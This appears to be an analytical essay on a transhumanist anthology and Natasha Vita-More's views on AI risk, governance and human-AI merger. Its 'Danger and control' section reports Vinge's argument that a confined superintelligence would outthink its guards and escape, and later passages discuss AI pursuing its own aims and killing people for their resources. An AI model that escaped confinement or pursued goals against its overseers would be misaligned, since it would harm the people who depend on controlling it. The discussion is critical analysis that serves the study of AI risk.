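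Anders Sandberg compares mathematical models of the process. In one of the simplest, knowledge *X* grows at a rate of *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, but if φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. For example, if *X* starts at 1, *g* is 0.05 per year and φ is 2, *X* becomes infinite after 20 years, while exponential growth with the same *g* would not quite triple it in that time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so this result is best read as a sign that another process must take over before then.

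Sandberg also describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that begins when machines approach human ability and start to do AI research. At the highest of three spending levels, the model reaches its singularity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it still takes only about 21 years. These results depend on the assumption that adding researchers, human or artificial, always shortens the time computing power per dollar takes to double. If good ideas became harder to find, progress could be much slower.

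Chapter 37 is a 1998 exchange in which eight writers, including More, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, debate the technological and economic aspects of Vinge's idea. Vita-More is not one of them.

### Danger and control

Vinge takes the danger most seriously. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in 2003. He thought it could lead to human extinction and rejected two possible safeguards, confining the AI and building strict rules into it. He compared a confined AI to a person locked up by people who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of planning in about half a minute of the guards' time, and so would eventually find a way out. Strict rules, he thought, would make the AI less capable, so competitors would prefer a version without them.

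The second objection is as much about politics as technology, because it would be weaker if governments could enforce the same rules on everyone. But Vinge thought a ban would fail because the military and economic rewards were too great.

Vinge's alternative was "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more intelligent. This is close to what Vita-More wants from the metabrain, and Vinge thought it was probably an easier route than pure AI. But he could not say it was safer. He thought amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder because humans evolved to compete violently. This is the most serious challenge in the book to the idea that AI is safer as part of a person, and Vita-More does not answer it in either of her chapters.

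The other contributors who see a danger offer less. Koene warns that people may never get another chance to upload if a rival intelligence arrives first, so he wants to speed up uploading. Moravec's essay suggests that this might not help, since uploads could still lose to AIs. Goertzel worries that people will misuse AGI or that it will reprogram itself harmfully, and he doubts that anyone can prove an AI friendly. He suggests keeping humanity closely involved and building AGI soon, before other technologies give it more ways to do damage. Building it soon is risky, because an early AGI could help develop those technologies faster. Minsky asks how to build an inventive machine that is "never inclined to go into business for itself", and leaves the question open.

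These passages on control fill only a few pages of a book of more than 450. No chapter title mentions controlling AI, and the Proactionary Principle, reprinted as chapter 26, concerns technology in general. The editors write of the superintelligences "we may become or create", but far more of the book is about becoming superintelligent than about controlling the superintelligences people create.

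### Unequal access and the book's reception

Hayles also criticised transhumanists for offering "little discussion of how access to advanced technologies would be regulated", and for assuming they would belong to the elite who could afford enhancement. In "Aesthetics", Vita-More replies that transhumanists discuss social and political issues more than almost anything else.

Her evidence does not show this. She cites Extropy Institute conferences on bioethics and economics, which she dates from 1992 to 2008, although the institute closed in 2006. She also quotes a 2004 press release which says that nobody should have absolute power to hinder medical advances. That is an argument against restricting technology, but a legal treatment can still cost too much for most people. The most relevant item is a note that her television programme broadcast segments on distributing technology around the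 world, based largely on Buckminster Fuller's plan. But her example is green energy, and she does not say who would pay for enhancement.

She could have made a better case by citing More's opening chapter, which quotes a definition of transhumanism that includes making enhancement technologies "widely available". But other chapters support Hayles. Bostrom lists inequality among the objections to becoming posthuman, then sets social consequences aside. Sandberg defends morphological freedom as a right to be left alone, which gives nobody a claim to help with the cost. Hayles was probably wrong if she meant that transhumanists ignored inequality, but right that they had not settled how to deal with it.

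Early notices of the book were favourable. The publisher's page for More and Vita-More quotes one from March 2013 that recommends it as a guide to current knowledge, though publishers choose praise. Szymański's Polish review, *„Kwintesencja” transhumanizmu* (2015), calls the book the "quintessence" of transhumanism in its title and credits Max More with founding the movement. In a note to "Aesthetics", Vita-More similarly attributes the modern philosophy of transhumanism to More's 1990 essay.

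Thomas (2024) is more critical in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. He quotes the editors' commitment to "inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge" and doubts that these values could survive advanced capitalism. He thinks that capitalism and transhumanism tend to treat everything as a means to an end, and that transhumanists discuss enhancement without enough attention to the society that would produce it.

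That criticism fits Bostrom's chapter well, but it is less fair to the economic work that Sandberg reviews. In Hanson's models, AI first raises the demand for skilled workers, then replaces them as it becomes cheaper, and wages fall with the price of computers. In these models, people still grow richer if they keep their share of the capital, but someone who owned nothing could be worse off even in a booming economy, and might be unable to afford the enhancements that Vita-More hopes everyone will be free to choose.

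## What has she said about the risks and governance of AI?

Vita-More leaves the control of AI to other contributors in the *Reader*, but she has discussed it in talks and interviews. Her biography at Digital University lists a 2008 talk at the first AGI conference, "The Law of Intended Consequences", and a 2025 work, "What AGI Wants". *Natasha Vita-More on Singularity 1on1* (Danaylov, 2010) lists AI and the singularity among the subjects of her conversation with Danaylov. In her most detailed remarks, which date from 2018 or later, she expects AGI and mostly welcomes it, and she worries more about the people who control AI than about AI escaping control.

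### When AGI might come

Vita-More said that AGI was "right around the corner" in *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, a FUTURES Podcast episode she recorded as executive director of Humanity+. She expected people to use it to think better and to become kinder and more empathic. In *Technology Fusion with Human Bodies Is Not for Perfection* (2023), she wrote that AI and robotics "are reaching" AGI, and that people would need both AGI and nanomedicine to live past the current maximum lifespan. She gave no year either time, so her predictions of AGI's arrival can't be checked.

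At the Beneficial AGI Summit in Istanbul in October 2025, Vita-More said she expects progress to come in "surges" instead of a single exponential singularity, according to Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025). She compared this to the evolution of cybernetic systems, which regulate themselves through feedback. At the same event, Ben Goertzel said AGI was 2 to 15 years away. Max More told FUTURES Podcast that he does not believe in the singularity, though he considers it compatible with transhumanism.

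Surges are plausible because AI depends on chips, data and new ideas, which do not all improve at the same rate. But the prediction is less reassuring than it sounds, because one large surge could take AI past human ability before governments had time to respond, even if a long plateau followed.

### Fire, fear and the pause letter

Vita-More spoke most directly about danger in January 2024, in Ross Dawson's podcast *Natasha Vita-More on transhumanism, brain health, increasing neuroplasticity, and beneficial AGI*. She was concerned that so many people had joined "the bandwagon of existential risk", and she mentioned the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. In that letter, published in March 2023, the institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.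 Vita-More wanted people to slow down "a little bit in our fear of the future", but not in developing AI. This amounts to opposing the letter's main demand, so she probably did not sign it.

Vita-More's view of the later Statement on Superintelligence is unclear. In October 2025, the statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. It came up at the Istanbul summit, but Mindplex's reporter, who opposed it, did not attribute any opinion on it to her.

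She told Dawson that AI is a tool like fire, which gave early humans warmth and light. In a statement for the 2024 summit in Panama City, quoted on the BGI Summit website, she wrote that AI "arouses deep-rooted fears" but could also help to cure diseases, solve energy problems and meet basic needs. She pointed out that fear had not stopped explorers from sailing unknown seas or astronauts from walking on the Moon.

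Neither comparison rebuts the main argument for existential risk. Fire can kill, but it does not make plans or try to stop people from putting it out. The explorers and astronauts mostly risked their own lives, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Vita-More also told Dawson that fear takes over when people fall back on old neural pathways. That may explain why some people are afraid, but it does not show that their fear is unfounded.

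People familiar with transhumanism can still disagree about the risks of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager, and *The AI Doomers* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025) describes him as once the most extreme advocate of building superintelligence quickly. He now campaigns to stop it. He argues that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the matter and energy that keep them alive. Calling AI a tool assumes that it will not have such aims, which is the point in dispute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (January 2026) reports that Vita-More has since discussed AI with him in an online debate that included More and Anders Sandberg.

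### The Proactionary Principle

Vita-More does not think that people should build everything they can. She told Dawson to apply the Proactionary Principle to AI, a rule that grew out of a debate about medicine. In 2003, the US President's Council on Bioethics published *Beyond Therapy*, a report critical of human enhancement. The Extropy Institute responded in 2004 with the Vital Progress Summit, a virtual conference. According to Calum Chace's account of her London Futurists Podcast interview, Vita-More produced and chaired the summit, where the principle originated.

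The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people to hold back a technology that might do serious harm until its supporters have shown it to be safe. More's principle starts from the freedom to innovate and requires people to count the harm done by delay as well. A rule that kept a dangerous drug off the market would prevent some deaths, but it might also delay a drug that would have prevented more.

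More's 2005 wording of the principle places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, while Vita-More wrote in her 2020 manifesto that the principle places it on "all sides of the debate". Her version is fairer, since the developer of a risky product usually knows the most about it. But if everyone has to prove their case, people also need to know what to do when nobody can, as is usual with a new AI system.

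Vita-More told Dawson that people should first look at all sides of the issue. They should not use a technology that is too dangerous, she said, but should try one that is less dangerous than what is already happening. If the danger is unknown, she said they should proceed step by step.

The six-month pause is a good test of these steps. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the pause delayed this benefit by six months, 3 million more people would die. Suppose the extra time also let researchers reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. On average, the pause would save more lives than the delay would lose if it reduced that chance by more than about 1 in 2,700.

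The calculation uses an invented benefit, and it leaves out future generations and the possibility that a less careful developer would use the pause to catch up. But it shows why people who accept the same principle can disagree about a pause, since the answer depends on a small change in probability that nobody knows how to measure.

The case therefore falls under her last step, which is for unknown dangers. Developers might train a somewhat more capable model, test it, and continue only if it passed. Vita-More compares this to skiing, where beginners practise on gentle slopes before difficult ones. The comparison works as long as the early falls are minor. With AI, the method needs tests that can detect a dangerous model before it does serious damage, and developers who will stop when a model fails.

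If such tests do not exist, her own rule is a reason to wait until they do. Her opposition to slowing development follows from the principle only if the next step is safe enough, and she did not argue that it is.

More and Goertzel have taken a position similar to hers. According to Mindplex, they defended a proactionary approach to AGI at the Istanbul summit against the futurists David Wood and Gregory Stock, who argued for a precautionary one. Goertzel remarked that neither opponent was really a "doomer".

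### Who should control AI?

On FUTURES Podcast, Vita-More asked, "Who's really going to be programming the AI?" She doubted that people were mature enough for some kinds of open collaboration, and complained that Wikipedia editors could remove credit from those who deserved it. She also planned to work internationally on legislation and governance, using morphological freedom and the Proactionary Principle.

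Vita-More's most specific concern is in her 2020 manifesto, which connects AI in medicine and anti-ageing databases with ownership of the body. The connection is sensible, but owning a body does not settle who controls information about it. A patient may own her heart while a hospital holds the scan, and a company may have trained an AI on thousands of such scans. If the patient later withdraws her consent, the hospital can delete its copy, but the company may not be able to remove what the AI learned from it. A metabrain would make the problem worse, because its records could include the patient's thoughts. Besides the right to refuse the device, she would need rules about who could read the data, who could change the software, and what would happen if the manufacturer went out of business.

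In her 2023 text, Vita-More puts much of the responsibility on individuals. She writes that people who connect their biology to an AI agree to expose themselves, so they need to understand the consequences. She adds that governance is not only for legislators and that people should rely on those with better information.

Personal responsibility makes sense for someone deciding whether to accept an implant, as long as the risks fall mainly on that person. It works less well for training a powerful AI system, because people can't protect themselves, however careful they are, from a system that a company on another continent has built. Only the developers, or governments with power over them, can prevent that kind of harm.

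Other speakers at the Istanbul summit had more developed proposals. Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025) describes the work of Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research group, with a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. In May 2025, the council accepted a report on governing the transition to AGI, which warned that competition was leading countries and companies to put speed before security. The council later recommended a special session of the General Assembly whose agenda would include the threat from AGI. Vita-More's call for international governance is compatible with these proposals, but she has been less specific about who should do what.

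In the January 2024 interview, Vita-More confirmed to Dawson that she had joined the advisory board of Beneficial AGI, an organisation that discusses these questions. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Natasha Vita-More* calls her a board member, but the advisory title is safer because she confirmed it herself. Goertzel's company SingularityNET runs the Beneficial AGI Summit. SingularityNET's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025* (2025) described her as founder of the Human+AI Project. Her advisory role gives her a chance to influence the discussion, but does not make her responsible for Goertzel's technical plans.

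Humanity+ takes a favourable but very general position. In *Our Mission*, it supports "high-impact technology" and its ethical use, and wants to correct misconceptions about AI, AGI and the singularity. It does not say which AI systems should be illegal or who should inspect them. In a passage she signed on the same page, Vita-More acknowledges that bioethicists and others fear "dangerous outcomes for our species". The organisation repeats much of that passage in its own voice, so the two positions are close here, but neither she nor the organisation says how serious the danger is.

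### Rights for robots

In the 2023 text, Vita-More asks people to be aware of robots' rights because robots might develop a consciousness different from the human kind. She is firm that robots must never be "servants and slaves", and says that humanity should have learned from its past prejudices. But she ends by asking readers, without answering, whether robots should have rights similar to those of humans. Her position is more tentative than the publisher's summary, which says that she "believes in robots' rights".

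This is hard to reconcile with what she told Dawson a year later, when she described AI as a tool. A tool has no interests, so nobody can enslave it. She could avoid the contradiction by distinguishing today's AI from a future conscious AGI, but she would then need a way to tell when a system had become conscious, because without one a company could call its AI a tool for as long as that was profitable.

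If the AGI in Primo Posthuman's artificial body became conscious, the wearer's right to alter her own body could conflict with the AGI's right not to be altered. Switching off the prosthetic might count as killing someone. Morphological freedom doesn't resolve this conflict, because it assumes that each body belongs to one person.

### Could enhanced people keep up with AI?

Vita-More favours combining people with AI. She says she told a forum in Seoul in 2017 that "trans-humanity" was a necessary evolution for adjusting to rapid technological change, especially in AI. Mindplex reports that in Istanbul she presented her Human+AI project, which treats people as part of a "bio-cybernetic hybrid ecosystem". She compared her body design to in-vitro fertilisation, which was once controversial and is now ordinary. She also said that humans had never been "pure", since their cells contain mitochondria,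 which descend from bacteria.

The mitochondria are a less comforting example than she suggests. The merger was a great success for the combined organism, but mitochondria, whose ancestors lived independently, have lost most of their genes and cannot survive outside the cell. Someone who wants to keep control of her own life has reason to worry about becoming the dependent partner in such a merger.

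The early Extropians had a similar plan. One speaker in *The AI Doomers* recalls that the group resolved that "rather than fighting it, we would integrate with it". The transcript does not label its speakers, so the words could be More's or Vita-More's. She holds that people should adapt by joining with AI. This is a weaker claim than saying that enhancement would let people keep pace with it, and neither this remark nor her talk in Seoul quite amounts to the stronger claim.

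A good argument supports the stronger claim. An implant could connect its owner to an AI system elsewhere, much as a phone connects its owner to the internet, so it would not need to contain a better brain itself. Whenever the developer improved the AI, the owner would benefit without another operation. People who worked this way would share in AI's progress, so they could not easily end up merely watching it.

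But the connection does not exist yet, while AI is already advancing. Vita-More told Dawson in 2024 that uploading was not possible and that work on copying brain processes was at "the beginning stages". She advised people to look after their brains in the meantime with exercise, sleep and new skills. In October 2025, panellists in Istanbul still discussed brain–AI implants as a possibility, while Goertzel pointed to AI tools that already solved complex mathematical problems. In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. No implant has given a healthy person a comparable increase in intelligence.

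The difference in speed is likely to last. A company can send a better model to millions of users in a day, while a better implant may need new surgery and years of clinical trials. A careful regulator will not approve an implant faster just because AI has improved.

Even with a perfect connection, the owner's own brain would limit how fast they could work. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours. The AI can do 90 hours of the work almost instantly, and the other ten need the person's judgment. The person now finishes ten times as fast, but improving the AI further won't help unless they hand over some of those ten hours too. An AI working alone doesn't have this limit. The owner can keep up with it by delegating more judgment, but eventually the AI will be doing nearly all the thinking.

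Enhancement also does not solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A separate AI gets its aims from its own training, so giving its developers implants would not change the AI's aims. In Istanbul, a panellist asked why people could not simply give AI the objective of serving humanity, but according to Mindplex, nobody knows how to program such an objective into today's dominant kinds of AI.

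More intelligent researchers might find out how, which is the best reason to think enhancement would help. But they would have to succeed before someone built a dangerous system, and enhancement would also let other engineers build one sooner.

Vita-More's hope that AGI will make people kinder has a similar weakness. Kinder people would be less likely to misuse AI, the danger she talks about most, but they could still build an AI that did something they never intended. An AI that shapes its owner's emotions would also need to be aligned first, because if it had the wrong aims, it could change how its owner felt about those aims.
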